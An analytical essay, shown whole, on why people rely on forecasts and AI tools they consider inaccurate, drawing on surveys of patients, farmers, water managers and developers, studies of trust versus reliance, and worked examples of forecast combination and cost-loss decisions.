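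The researchers emailed a survey to 1,207 active users of the app in 2022. Only 115 (9.5%) replied, and the analysis includes 111 of them. Of these, 53 said they had looked at the forecast at least once in the past month. When asked whether it was "accurate enough to be useful", 11 of the 53 (20.8%) disagreed, 39.6% neither agreed nor disagreed, and 39.7% agreed.

About 60% of the 53 people reported using the forecast in some way, which is a stronger form of reliance than just looking at it. The most common uses were helping their state of mind (28%) and scheduling social activities and travel (17%). Perceived accuracy made no significant difference to these uses, or to how people responded to times of high or low risk. People in both the positive and the neutral groups often said the forecast made them feel more in control.

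However, only 11 people were in the group that disagreed, so the researchers could have missed quite a large difference. Their result doesn't show that there was none, and their discussion suggests there was one. They write that users with less confidence in the forecast were less likely to change their behaviour and often felt "no difference" between high and low risk. This would fit the statistical result if doubters did use the forecast less but the sample was too small to confirm it.

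The survey relied on memory, though the app could in principle have logged who opened the forecast and when. It also collected little information about people who gave up on the forecast. Another 35 respondents had access to it but hadn't opened it in the past month. Some of them may have stopped because it was wrong, but the researchers asked them how they would use a forecast in theory instead of what they thought of this one. Three months later, 41 of the 111 answered a second survey. Many who had been neutral now agreed or disagreed strongly, which suggests that at least some people try a forecast for a while before deciding whether to trust it.

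Nine of the neutral users also gave interviews, and eight of them described the app as useful or expected later versions to be. One said it offered "a little bit of insight that I don't have from anywhere else." Someone who has lived for years with seizures that come without warning may reasonably think a rough guide is worth checking for a few seconds. But one survey respondent reported feeling more comfortable doing stressful things when the app showed less risk, and acting on a wrong forecast could be dangerous for that person. Stirling and colleagues didn't compare users' opinions with the forecast's accuracy, so nobody can tell from this study which users were right.

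### Forecasts for days and forecasts for seasons

The drivers and most of the patients were using forecasts for the next few hours or days. Farmers also use forecasts that look much further ahead. *The Use of Climate Information in Midwest Agriculture* (Cabrini, Schnitkey and Irwin, 2023) draws on interviews with 12 farmers in Illinois and 181 responses to an online survey of subscribers to a farm-economics website. Most farmers said they used short-term forecasts to decide when to plant, spray or fertilize. Fewer used seasonal forecasts based on El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that shifts weather around the world. Although 72% checked these forecasts, 50% said they had no influence on any farm decision, so at least a fifth checked a forecast they didn't act on. One farmer said, "I pay attention to it, but I don't know how much I use it."

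That remark is a reason for caution about every survey of this kind, since a farmer who doesn't know how much he uses a forecast can't report it accurately. But the general pattern is plausible. Farmers thought the seasonal forecasts were less reliable, and they were cautious where a mistake would be hard to undo. About 90% said that no forecast affected which crops they planted, and most stuck to an even split between corn and soybeans. But about 40% let the seasonal forecast influence when they sold, including some whose choice of crops it hadn't affected. One explained that he might hold on to his crop if a drought looked likely, because the price should then rise.

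The contrast between short and long horizons is less clear in an older and larger survey. *Understanding Farmers' Forecast Use* (Hu, PytlikZillig and colleagues, 2006) analysed 698 replies to a questionnaire mailed in 2003 to all 2,211 farm operators in three counties of eastern Nebraska. Farmers named accuracy as the biggest obstacle to using forecasts. Even so, for most kinds of decision, 60% to 70% said that weather information or forecasts had influenced them at least somewhat in 2002. On a scale from 0 to 6, short-term forecasts had more influence than long-term ones on summer decisions such as spraying and irrigation (3.4 against 2.9), but less on crop insurance (2.6 against 3.3), sales (2.1 against 2.9) and decisions up to planting (2.7 against 3.1).

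These answers are roughly what we would expect if farmers match the forecast to the decision. A forecast of tomorrow's rain doesn't help a farmer choose insurance for the whole year. But that makes it hard to explain why around 40% said that short-term forecasts, which cover at most two weeks, had a moderate to great influence on their insurance, which they had to buy by 15 March for the whole season. Hu and colleagues couldn't explain this. Perhaps some farmers were reporting how much they cared about the weather in general.

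The Nebraska survey doesn't show how many of the farmers who complained about accuracy also let forecasts influence them. It does show that farmers who expected more help from forecasts generally reported more influence, with correlations mostly between 0.3 and 0.7. Hu and colleagues also suspected that farmers underrated short-term forecasts, which had improved a lot. The highest average rating for any type of forecast and any purpose was only 4.16 out of 7, for the usefulness of short-term forecasts in deciding how much to spray and irrigate. If the researchers were right, many of these farmers should have relied on short-term forecasts more.

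Doubts about seasonal forecasts are better founded in Europe, where El Niño has less effect and the forecasts are weaker as a result. Bruno Soares and Dessai (2016), in *Barriers and enablers to the use of seasonal climate forecasts*, interviewed people at 75 organisations, including energy companies, water suppliers and transport agencies, in 2013 and 2014. Fifty of the organisations didn't use seasonal forecasts. The most common reason, given by only 14, was that the forecasts seemed unreliable. Ten said the forecasts weren't relevant to their work, and seven didn't know what was available.

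The 25 users had many of the same doubts. Twelve read the forecasts as background information, and one said, "we can't use it for a professional decision." The other 13 used them to help plan things like maintenance or outside contracts. None had made the forecasts part of a standard procedure or an operating model, although one was working on it. These organisations relied on forecasts they doubted, but they mostly had a person decide how to act on them.

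The organisations read the forecasts only partly for their accuracy. An energy company said it "cannot afford not to look at them because others look at it." Some large companies compared forecasts from several suppliers and treated disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. Two organisations used seasonal forecasts for clients outside Europe, where the forecasts are better. These organisations adjusted their reliance to the forecast's quality, which is close to what Lee and See call resolution. The sample probably overstates how common this is, since about half of the organisations already belonged to a project for making seasonal forecasts more usable.

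### Water managers who turned forecasts down

Many people who call a forecast unreliable don't use it. For *Weather Forecasts are for Wimps* (2005), Rayner, Lach and Ingram conducted more than 120 interviews in the late 1990s with people at American water agencies and related organisations in Southern California, the Pacific Northwest and the Washington, DC area. They wanted to know why so few water managers used the new seasonal forecasts based on El Niño. The reason managers gave most often was that the forecasts were unreliable.

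Almost none of the managers knew how reliable the forecasts were. Only one had evaluated them, as part of his job, and another had asked a meteorologist, who told him they were "not very reliable." Several managers said they would need at least 90% confidence, but had trouble explaining why they chose that figure or what it would mean. According to Rayner and colleagues, the forecasts were right slightly more than half the time about whether a month would be above, near or below average in temperature or rainfall. One manager complained that forecasts were no better than tossing a coin. The seasonal forecasts were right about half the time, but if the three outcomes are equally likely, guessing is right only a third of the time.

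The managers' behaviour didn't follow their stated standard closely either. Before the El Niño winter of 1997, some emergency managers who said they would need proof of accuracy before acting sandbagged buildings and plugged holes in manhole covers anyway, because the public was worried. Another manager paid a private company for forecasts based on free government ones, though he doubted the company's were any more accurate. The company's forecasts arrived every Friday at four o'clock, in time to plan weekend staffing.

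Most of the managers constantly used weather forecasts for the next three days or less, and called them highly reliable and crucial to their work. But managers also often joked about the weather service. One said, "I've never seen a weather forecast that is worthwhile." An interviewer who took these jokes literally would have concluded that the whole industry relied on forecasts it considered worthless. Most of that contradiction disappeared when the researchers asked about forecasts for specific time horizons.

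Rayner and colleagues think the complaint about reliability often hid other reasons. The managers saw success as not being noticed. If something went wrong when they used established methods, the public would soon forget it, but if they had tried a new forecast, "heads will roll." Their systems also had so much spare capacity that many decisions could wait until a few hours before a storm. Such a manager has little to gain from a seasonal forecast, even a fairly good one. Calling it unreliable is a simple way to say so, and forecasters may then spend years improving its accuracy without persuading the manager to use it.

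The researchers found some of this study's interviewees by asking earlier ones for names, and they didn't count how many people held each view. Their evidence of whether people used the forecasts comes almost entirely from what people said. But the study shows that people may call a forecast "inaccurate" to excuse ignoring it as well as to describe it, so it is risky to treat the word as a measure of what they believe.

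### Doubtful users of AI assistants

AI assistants are a newer and much more common example of a tool that people both criticise and use. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), Pal, Duddu and colleagues interviewed eight computer science graduate students for about an hour each. The students compared explanations of electrical engineering concepts written by people or by an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The labels showing who wrote each explanation were sometimes missing or swapped. The students also talked about where they went for help in their own studies.

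Students in one study said they trusted teaching assistants more than AI but often avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent or being a nuisance. They used AI a lot despite distrusting its answers, because it was private and always available. One called it "terrible at math" but said it was the only option at two in the morning. Another admitted to using it "way more than I probably should." The researchers conclude that trust depends on how competent a source seems, while reliance depends on how easy and comfortable it is to use.

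Eight students are too few to generalize from, and the researchers had no logs of how often the students used AI or what they did with its answers. The student working at two in the morning also isn't entirely free to ignore the tool, because nobody else is awake to ask. The admission about using AI more than one should is stronger evidence, because that student seems to have had a choice and regretted it.

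Surveys of software developers cover far more people. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, has surveyed them about AI since 2023. In its *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), 78.5% said they used AI tools in their development work, and 47.1% did so every day. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that in the same survey 46% distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and only 33% trusted it. If roughly the same people answered both questions, at least 24.5% of them used AI tools while distrusting their accuracy, and the true share could be as high as 46%.

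Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), the latest edition, received answers from 30,903 people in 169 countries. TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* reports that only 17.2% used no AI tools. The survey's main results on trust no longer concern accuracy in general. *PythonでもSQLでもない、2026年「最も使う言語」*, from the Japanese news site ITmedia, reports that nearly half of respondents said they trust AI when they can verify its work, and just 6.6% trust it for important decisions. At least three-quarters of respondents therefore use AI without trusting it for important decisions. This is consistent, since they may well use it only for unimportant ones.

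The figures from the two years don't form a trend. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that Stack Overflow changed its question about AI use in 2026, and that respondents choose to take part, mostly after seeing the survey on the company's own website or email list. All of the use is self-reported. Although many developers can choose their tools, some employers require them to use AI, and other developers feel pressure to use it without a formal requirement. One engineer in Entrepreneur's *Here’s What a Survey of 30,903 Professionals Reveals About Work and Burnout* (2026) said his manager wasn't pushing him to use AI, but that he would be left behind if he didn't keep up.

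Many developers seem to act on their doubts. In a 2026 survey of 28,945 developers by JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools, 58% said they spent more time reviewing what AI produced, and 42% spent more time correcting or rewriting it, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察*. A developer can run code and often find out within minutes whether it works, before anyone depends on it. This makes it fairly safe to use a tool that is often wrong. A driver can't verify tonight's earnings forecast before going out to work, as a developer can with code. But she can check last week's forecasts if she has kept them.

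## How closely does stated trust track reliance?

People who report more trust in a tool rely on it, on average, only slightly more than people who report less. An employer would therefore learn little about how far planners rely on a forecast by asking them how much they trust it.

### Differences between people

In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed studies of the correlation between trust and "dependence", their word for behaviour such as acting on an alarm, accepting a recommendation or switching on an automatic system. They found that the average correlation across people was quite low. Patton's dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (2023), contains an earlier version of the review and lists 25 correlations from ten papers. They range from −0.23 to 0.71, where 1 would mean that reliance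 rises in exact step with trust and 0 that the two have no linear relation. Eight are negative, and the mean is about 0.15, so differences in trust account for only about 2% of the differences in reliance.

The most extreme correlations, 0.71 and −0.23, come from groups of only six and 18 people. The seven correlations from groups of at least 100 range from −0.06 to 0.44 and average 0.20 when weighted by group size. The true average may be slightly lower than the average of the listed figures, because one paper gave a figure for a significant correlation but not for a non-significant one. All of these studies are human-factors research on automation, so they are only indirect evidence about planners and sales forecasts.

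In a separate analysis, Patton and Wickens examined experiments that varied the automation's reliability. Higher reliability raised both trust and dependence, but trust ratings rose twice as fast. The factor of two is less certain than the direction because trust ratings and rates of use have no common unit.

These two results are compatible. Suppose a supplier improves a demand forecast, and a planning team's average trust rises from 3 to 5 out of 7 while the share of forecasts the team accepts rises from 60% to 70%. Trust and reliance have both risen for the team, but the planner who trusts the forecast most may still override it most often, perhaps because she handles the products with the most promotions. The team's manager can learn something from a fall in average trust, but can't use individual scores to work out who is ignoring the forecast.

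### Army aviators with optional automation

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested the link between stated trust and reliance in seventeen US Army aviators, who averaged almost 2,200 flight hours. Each aviator completed four simulator trials of about five minutes, tracking a target, managing resources, monitoring systems and handling communications all at once. They could hand any of these tasks to automation at any time, and a prompt suggested doing so when their performance dropped. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two.

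The aviators rated their general tendency to trust automation before the trials, and their trust in this system after each trial, using the 12-item scale from Jian and colleagues. Aviators with a greater general tendency to trust automation also trusted this system more. But neither score predicted how long they kept the automation on, whether they switched it on unprompted, or whether they followed the prompts.

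The task made much more difference to whether aviators used the automation. Over the 68 trials, they chose to hand over resource management in 59 and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when they reported a heavier workload. Reliability did not significantly affect use. Ranes and colleagues suggest this may be because the aviators considered even 70% reliability good enough. An extra 10 percentage points of time with the automation on was associated with a task score about one point higher.

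Ranes and colleagues call this a gap between belief and behaviour, but their sample is too small to show that trust had no effect. With 17 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a real correlation of 0.15 or even 0.30. It does show that aviators' workload and the type of task can strongly affect reliance when trust scores predict it poorly.

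### A correlation that seems to change sign

A recent experiment with an AI fact-checker found a stronger link between stated trust and reliance. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) recruited 208 people online and gave each of them eight claims, such as that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics. For each claim, an AI predicted "true" or "false" and gave a level of certainty. Participants could open two documents of evidence before choosing whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research. One group also saw an explanation of the AI's verdict, another saw an explanation of its uncertainty, and a third saw neither. At the end, all participants answered ten questions about their trust in the AI.

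Across all 208 people, trust correlated with using the AI's predictions at 0.425. But Warren and colleagues also report a negative correlation within every group: −0.35 for people given explanations of uncertainty, −0.17 for those given explanations of the verdict and −0.35 for those given neither. Taken literally, these correlations mean that more trusting people relied on the AI more overall but less within each group.

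Such reversals can happen. If one group had used a far better AI than another, its members might have trusted and followed the AI much more, and this difference between groups could have outweighed a negative relation inside each group. But for three correlations averaging −0.29 to produce an overall correlation of 0.425, group membership would have to explain a large share of the variation in trust and reliance, for instance about 55% of each. It explained less than 2% of either. Average trust was 33.4, 33.9 and 32.0 on a scale from 10 to 50, and participants in the three groups used the AI's prediction 52%, 58% and 54% of the time. With groups this similar, the negative correlations would give an overall figure of about −0.3.

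At least one of the reported figures must therefore be wrong or mislabelled. Warren and colleagues don't say which choice they coded as the higher number. If they accidentally reversed the coding for the group analyses, the correct figures would be 0.35, 0.17 and 0.35, which are still too low to produce 0.425. More likely, the group figures describe something else. They may belong to the analysis of trust and use of the evidence, because their average of −0.29 is exactly the overall correlation reported there. The 0.425 looks sound, because the accompanying regression has the same sign and explains 18% of the variation, which is 0.425 squared. The negative figures are not good evidence that people who trust more rely less.

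*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, the doctoral thesis of one of the researchers, reports the same experiment with the same figures. Both publications draw on one dataset, so their agreement doesn't confirm the result.

The thesis makes one useful change by calling the trust questionnaire a measure of "subjective reliance". Four of the questionnaire's ten items ask about depending on the AI, for example whether the respondent would feel comfortable acting on its information. Such questions probably predict reliance better than questions about honesty or good intentions. Participants also completed the questionnaire after making all eight decisions, so some may have judged their trust partly by what they had just done. Both factors could make the correlation higher than it would be for a measure of trust alone, taken beforehand.

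### Distrust can change how people use a tool

A person who distrusts a tool may keep using it but check it more. In the fact-checking experiment, people with less trust said they used the evidence more often. On claims where participants used the evidence, they followed the AI 50% of the time, compared with 64% on other claims. In studies that tracked where people looked, Patton also found that the more people trusted the automation, the less they monitored it, with an average correlation of −0.31. That is twice as strong as the average correlation for reliance, but it is based on only three correlations, from one study with 35 people and another with six.

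Distrust could also lead someone to alter a forecast in ways her company might not notice. Suppose a tool predicts sales of between 80 and 120 units, and a planner who distrusts it submits a range of 90 to 110, even though doubting a forecast is normally a reason to allow for more error. Both ranges have a midpoint of 100, so a weight of advice calculated from the midpoints would indicate that she followed the tool completely. But if the tool's range was about right, she will hold too little safety stock.

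### Why the correlation is usually weak

Trust and reliance respond to different things, and the same change can raise one while lowering the other. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, when a task gets harder for both a person and an automated aid, the person may rely on the aid more because she is struggling, even where she would do better alone. The aid also makes more errors, and if these are obvious, she may trust it less. On a stormy day, a grid controller could therefore rely on a wind forecast more than usual while trusting it less.

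Reliance also depends on how confident people are in their own ability. In three experiments where people could choose whether to use automation, Patton found that they used it more when their trust in it was high relative to that confidence. If two planners both rate a sales forecast 4 out of 7, but one rates her own judgement 6 and the other rates hers 2, the second has much more reason to follow the forecast. A questionnaire about the tool alone doesn't measure this difference.

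Stated trust and reliance can also change at different speeds. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, people worked with an AI that went through a period of errors and then recovered. Their performance with the AI and their reported reliance on it returned to earlier levels, but they still trusted it less than before. This is one way people can come to use a tool they complain about.

Another reason is that trust scales usually ask about a tool in general, whereas people decide whether to rely on it case by case. In the fact-checking experiment, participants used the AI's prediction 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong, a difference that a single trust score can't show. Averaging over many decisions helps, but eight claims give only a rough measure of a person's reliance, and random error weakens correlations. If the true correlation is 0.30, and noise accounts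 for 20% of the variation in trust scores and 50% of the variation in measured reliance, the expected measured correlation is only 0.19.

A correlation also shrinks when the people in a study are very similar. Suppose the correlation between trust and reliance is 0.5 among all the planners in an industry. At one company, planners' trust varies half as much, perhaps because those who hated the tool have left. If the underlying relation is the same, the correlation in that company will be about 0.28. The correlation can also shrink if nearly everyone follows the forecast nearly every day, because reliance then hardly varies.

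A weak correlation between trust and reliance across people therefore doesn't show that trust has little effect on how much any one person relies on a forecast. A planner who loses faith in a forecast after a bad week may well start to override it, even if she still follows it more than a colleague who trusts it completely.

### Should designers aim for the right level of trust?

Much research on AI advice assumes that people will rely on a tool appropriately if their trust matches its quality. The low correlations between stated trust and reliance are a problem for this view, though it doesn't require trust to predict reliance perfectly. Lee and See wrote that trust guides reliance without determining it. Patton cites three studies in which trust helped to explain why people used more reliable automation more. Chancey and Handley, in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, propose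 that trust plays this role only when the operator faces a clear choice and depending on the automation involves some risk. If they are right, experiments in which participants have nothing to lose may underestimate how much trust affects a grid controller's reliance.

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that researchers now apply this approach to decisions it doesn't fit. They imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail as a storm approaches. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. She takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. Her trust in the tool was justified, since it was right about the distance, but distance was only a small part of her problem. She might have done better to wait, turn back or call someone with more experience, and the tool's answer didn't help her consider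 any of these.

Benk and Sokol's argument depends on a distinction between small-world and large-world problems. In a small-world problem, the possible outcomes are known and their probabilities can be known, while in a large-world problem some of the outcomes, options or goals are unknown. To say that someone's trust is well calibrated, a researcher needs a correct answer to compare with the AI's output, a standard that stays the same and a settled list of options. Benk and Sokol think large-world problems often lack all of these. An AI may even change what its user wants, which changes the standard for judging whether she was right to trust it.

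They also point out that following an AI is only one way to handle uncertainty. People can adopt a rule, stick to a routine or proceed in small steps that are easy to reverse. An AI could help them choose among these strategies or work out what they want, but that help can't be measured in an experiment where participants can only accept or reject a recommendation.

One answer to this objection is to judge reliance by the quality of decisions, as Guo and colleagues do with their ideal user. Benk and Sokol reply that this method works only once someone has specified the options, the possible outcomes and how much each is worth. They accept that calibrating trust is useful for well-defined problems. Their alternative is to judge a decision by how it was made, but they admit that most people would find it absurd to call the injured hiker's decision a success.

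Their objection has less force for most short-range forecasts, because the outcome can soon be measured. A controller can compare a forecast of tomorrow's peak demand with the actual figure the day after. The decisions that follow are sometimes less well defined. Some of the gig drivers whom Chen and colleagues interviewed treated their earnings estimates as targets, so the forecast shaped their goals. Someone with epilepsy who sees a high risk of a seizure on Saturday has to decide how much a friend's wedding is worth to her, however accurate her forecasts have been.

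Even when the problem is well defined, changing a person's overall trust is an imprecise way to correct their reliance. The operator with the 100 days of forecasts mainly needed to learn when the tool fails, and she could not have learned that by raising or lowering her overall trust in it.

Patton gives a different reason to care about trust. An operator who must depend on a tool she distrusts may feel more stress and spend more time monitoring it, which leaves less attention for her other work. Improving her trust could therefore make her better at the rest of her job, even if she already relies on the tool appropriately.

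## When is it right to use an inaccurate forecast?

It is right to use an inaccurate forecast when decisions turn out better with it than without it. This can happen even if the operator's own judgement is more accurate than the tool, because combining two estimates can cancel some of their errors.

### The best weight for a worse forecast

Suppose a stock planner's own sales estimates have an error of 10 units and a tool's forecasts have an error of 15. (Both figures are standard deviations, a measure of typical error that counts large errors more heavily.) Neither source is too high or too low on average, and their errors are independent. If the planner gives the tool a weight of w and her own estimate the rest, the variance of her final error, which is its standard deviation squared, is

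(1 − w)² × 10² + w² × 15²

This is lowest when its slope with respect to w is zero, where 225w = 100(1 − w). The best weight is therefore 100 ÷ 325, or about 0.31, and the combined error falls to 8.3. If she expects to sell 100 units and the tool predicts 140, she should forecast about 112.

The planner doesn't have to get the weight exactly right. Weighting the two forecasts equally would give an error of 9.0, and any weight on the tool up to 0.62 is better than ignoring it. Following the tool completely would raise her error to 15. She can therefore truthfully call the tool less accurate than herself and still be right to move her forecast almost a third of the way towards it.

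*Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) traces the practice of combining forecasts to a 1969 paper by the economists Bates and Granger. According to the 2022 paper, combining often improves accuracy less than one might hope. The improvement is largest when two forecasts err in opposite directions, which is rare because forecasters tend to use similar methods and overlapping information.

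### When the tool makes the same mistakes

If the two errors have a correlation of r, the best weight becomes

w = (10² − r × 10 × 15) ÷ (10² + 15² − 2r × 10 × 15)

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the tool | Error at the best weight | Error if she splits the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 8.3 | 9.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 9.3 | 10.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.07 | 10.0 | 11.2 |
| 0.67 | 0 | 10.0 | 11.5 |

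When the correlation between their errors is 0.6, the planner gains almost nothing from the tool, and averaging the two forecasts equally is clearly less accurate than using her own. At 0.67 the tool adds nothing. In general, the best weight on the less accurate forecast reaches zero when the correlation equals the smaller error divided by the larger, here 10 ÷ 15 (Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang, 2023, *Too similar to combine?*).

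An operator who reads the same data as the tool may be in this position. Suppose the planner and the tool both start from last year's sales and the promotions calendar. She gets everything useful out of them, while the tool's forecast is her estimate plus random mistakes. If those mistakes have a standard deviation of 11.2, the tool's total error is 15 and correlates with hers at 0.67. She is right to ignore the tool, but a colleague who has never seen the promotions calendar might be right to follow it closely.

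Above 0.67, the formula gives the tool a negative weight, so the planner should move away from its forecast, because both sources are probably wrong in the same direction and the tool is further off. But Radchenko and colleagues warn that these weights can vary widely when the errors are estimated from data. They found that setting negative weights to zero often helps, although a cut-off somewhat below zero can do better. For a planner with a few months of records, ignoring the tool is the sensible choice.

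Byun and Wilder (2026) measured such correlations between people and OpenAI's GPT-5 in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*. On ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, the correlation was 0.96. GPT-5 was slightly more accurate than people there, but cautiously combining the two was no better than using recalibrated human forecasts alone. For predictions of the results of 43 social-science experiments, the correlation was only 0.22. GPT-5's squared error was almost three times that of people, but combining the two reduced the error of the recalibrated human forecasts by about 3%.

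They then told the model to reason as a contrarian. Its own forecasts of the experiments got worse, but the correlation fell to −0.34, and the gain from combining rose to about 6%. A less accurate tool had become more useful. (The ForecastBench figure needs some caution. Both people and GPT-5 had squared errors above 0.45, whereas anyone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.25. Something about the scoring may have inflated the correlation.)

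### Subtracting a bias

A tool whose forecasts are always exactly 20% too high is wrong every day of the year, but a planner who divides them by 1.2 has a perfect forecast. (Taking 20% off would overcorrect, turning 120 into 96.)

Real tools have random error as well as bias. Suppose the planner's tool, with its random error of 15, also runs 20 units too high on average. Its overall error is then √(20² + 15²) = 25, and anyone who looks only at that figure won't see that subtracting 20 from each forecast would reduce the error to 15. If the planner gives the tool a weight of 0.31 without correcting it, her estimates will be about 6 units too high on average and her overall error will be 10.3, slightly worse than if she had ignored the tool. If she subtracts 20 first, her error is 8.3 again.

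*Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) lists the steps that Bates and Granger recommended. The forecaster first checks each set of forecasts for bias, then corrects for the average bias in units or per cent, and only then gives more weight to the set with smaller errors. These steps don't require a long record. After 25 forecasts, the planner's estimate of the bias would typically be off by about 3 units.

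Some errors vary in size but persist from one period to the next. For these, *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) proposes adding a fraction of the last error to the next combined forecast. If last week's forecast was 12 units too low, a planner might add 6 to this week's. This correction often improved accuracy more than combining the forecasts had. Planners can make it by hand or have software apply it automatically.

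### Yes-or-no decisions

Many operators have to decide whether to act. Meteorologists have studied this kind of choice since the early twentieth century with the cost-loss model, in which an operator either pays a fixed cost for protection or risks a larger loss if a harmful event occurs. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* sets out the model in full.

Suppose a road manager has to decide each evening whether to grit a road. Gritting costs 1, ice on an ungritted road costs 10, and ice forms on 5% of nights. Her tool gives an alarm on 60% of icy nights and on 10% of the others. Over 1,000 nights she can expect:

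| | Ice | No ice |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 30 | 95 |
| No alarm | 20 | 855 |

Without the tool, her best policy is never to grit, which costs her 10 on each of the 50 icy nights, or 0.5 a night overall. If she grits after every alarm, she pays 125 for gritting and 200 for the 20 icy nights the tool missed, or 0.325 a night, even though 76% of the alarms are false. A forecast of "no ice" every night would be right more often than the tool, on 95% of nights rather than 88.5%, but it would not reduce her costs.

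Whether the tool is worth using depends on what gritting costs:

| Cost of gritting | Never grit | Always grit | Follow the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.225 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.263 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.325 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.575 |

The tool is useful only if gritting costs between 2.3% and 24% of the loss. After an alarm, the chance of ice is 30 in 125, or 24%, so gritting is never worthwhile if it costs more than that share of the loss. Without an alarm, the chance is 20 in 875, or 2.3%, so if gritting costs less than that share, she should grit every night.

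The same reasoning shows how many false alarms she should tolerate. When gritting costs a tenth of the loss, an alarm is worth acting on if it is right more than one time in ten. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, apply this to the villagers in the fable, who stopped responding after about two-thirds of the alarms had been false. Given what a wolf can do to a flock, they might have done better to tolerate as many as 90%. People who lose patience with a tool give up much of its benefit. If the road manager ignores half the alarms at random, her cost rises to 0.41, and she loses half of what the tool saved her.

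Richardson's real example is a yes-or-no forecast of rain five days ahead, from the European weather centre's model in the winter of 2001–02. Users whose protection cost about 30% of their potential loss could get up to 40% of the benefit of a perfect forecast, while those below 20% or above 60% got no benefit. The published cost-to-loss ratios he collected are mostly low: 3% for drying raisins, 2% to 5% for orchards, 1% to 12% for loading extra fuel on aircraft and 12.5% for gritting roads. Users with ratios like these would have had good reason to call that rain forecast useless, even though it was useful to users at 30%.

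A forecast that gives probabilities can help more users than a yes-or-no forecast, because each user can act when the probability exceeds her own ratio of cost to loss. In Richardson's data, every user gained more from the probabilities than from the yes-or-no forecast.

The model also shows why an accuracy ranking can be a poor guide to which forecast to use. In *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts in a cost-loss situation*, Gerlee, Lundh and colleagues (2026) took flu forecasts from a contest run by the US Centers for Disease Control and estimated their value to an official deciding whether to prepare for a severe season. They found no clear relationship between a forecasting model's value and its place in the contest's ranking. Most of the seven models were useful for some ratios of cost to loss, but five were worse, averaged over all the ratios, than using the historical frequency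 of severe seasons. Only one of the seasons they scored was severe, so another severe season could change these results a good deal.

The mismatch arises partly because standard scores treat forecasts that are too high and too low as equally bad. Gerlee and colleagues show that if two such forecasts lead to different decisions, the extra cost of following the high one is the cost of protection minus the expected loss. The road manager loses 0.5 more by following the high forecast when the chance of ice is 5%, but saves 2 when the chance is 30%. A bakery may face the same problem. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) reports that at one retailer, AI support made next-day sales forecasts more accurate and reduced waste, but total sales fell. If a lost sale costs the bakery more than an unsold loaf, better accuracy may have cost it money.

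### What else could she use?

An operator can be right to use an inaccurate forecast if it is better than her alternatives. "Inaccurate" usually means "far from perfect", and the alternatives are imperfect too. She could assume that tomorrow will be like today (persistence), use the long-run average for the season (climatology), or rely on her own judgement. The best alternative changes with the lead time, and so does the case for using the tool.

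In an invented example, a river's flow varies around its seasonal average with a standard deviation of 10, and the correlation between one day's flow and the next day's is 0.8. Errors are also given as standard deviations.

| Days ahead | Tool | Same as today | Seasonal average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 | 6.3 | 10 |
| 3 | 8.0 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 7 | 10.5 | 12.6 | 10 |

The tool is most accurate one day ahead, but there the operator could do better by reading today's gauge. Three days ahead the tool is worse than it was at one day, and it is now the best single source she has. By day seven she is better off with the seasonal average. (It may still be worth giving the tool some weight on days one and seven, if its errors differ enough from those of the alternative.)

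How far ahead a forecast is useful also depends on the user. Richardson reports that in spring 2002, the European centre's probability forecasts of unusually high pressure had no skill beyond day eight by one common score, but still had substantial skill at day ten by another. The first score equals the average benefit to users spread evenly over all ratios of cost to loss. The second is closer to the benefit for the user who gains most from the forecast. Forecasting later can make a forecast more or less useful. When Gerlee and colleagues made the flu forecasts later, up to five weeks into the season, one model's value rose and another's fell.

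The best alternative to an inaccurate forecast may be another forecast. NOAA's *ECONOMIC VALUE OF WEATHER FORECASTS* reports that, at 24 hours, most users gained more from an ensemble, a set of model runs that yields probabilities, than from a single detailed run, except those whose loss was about two to five times the cost of protection. From 72 hours on, all users gained more from the ensemble. As for human judgement, *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* cites a large retail field experiment in which automated forecasts did best when uncertainty was high and the horizon was short. Planners might be most tempted to override a forecast under those conditions.

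*Factors affecting the value of environmental predictions to the energy sector* (Davison, Gurtuna and colleagues, 2012) cites an American study that estimated accurate 24-hour temperature forecasts are worth $166 million a year to electricity producers, who use them to choose the cheapest mix of power plants. The saving each day is small, but it adds up because producers make this choice daily.

Their own figures for hydroelectric dams in Alberta are much lower. An operator with an accurate 48-hour forecast of the water flowing in can hold water back until the price of power rises, which makes a plant about 2% more valuable. That would be worth about $3 million a year across the province if dams could always store water. But they can't for nine months of the year, which reduces the annual value to $750,000. Even a perfect inflow forecast is worthless in those months, so an operator who ignores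 it isn't making a mistake.

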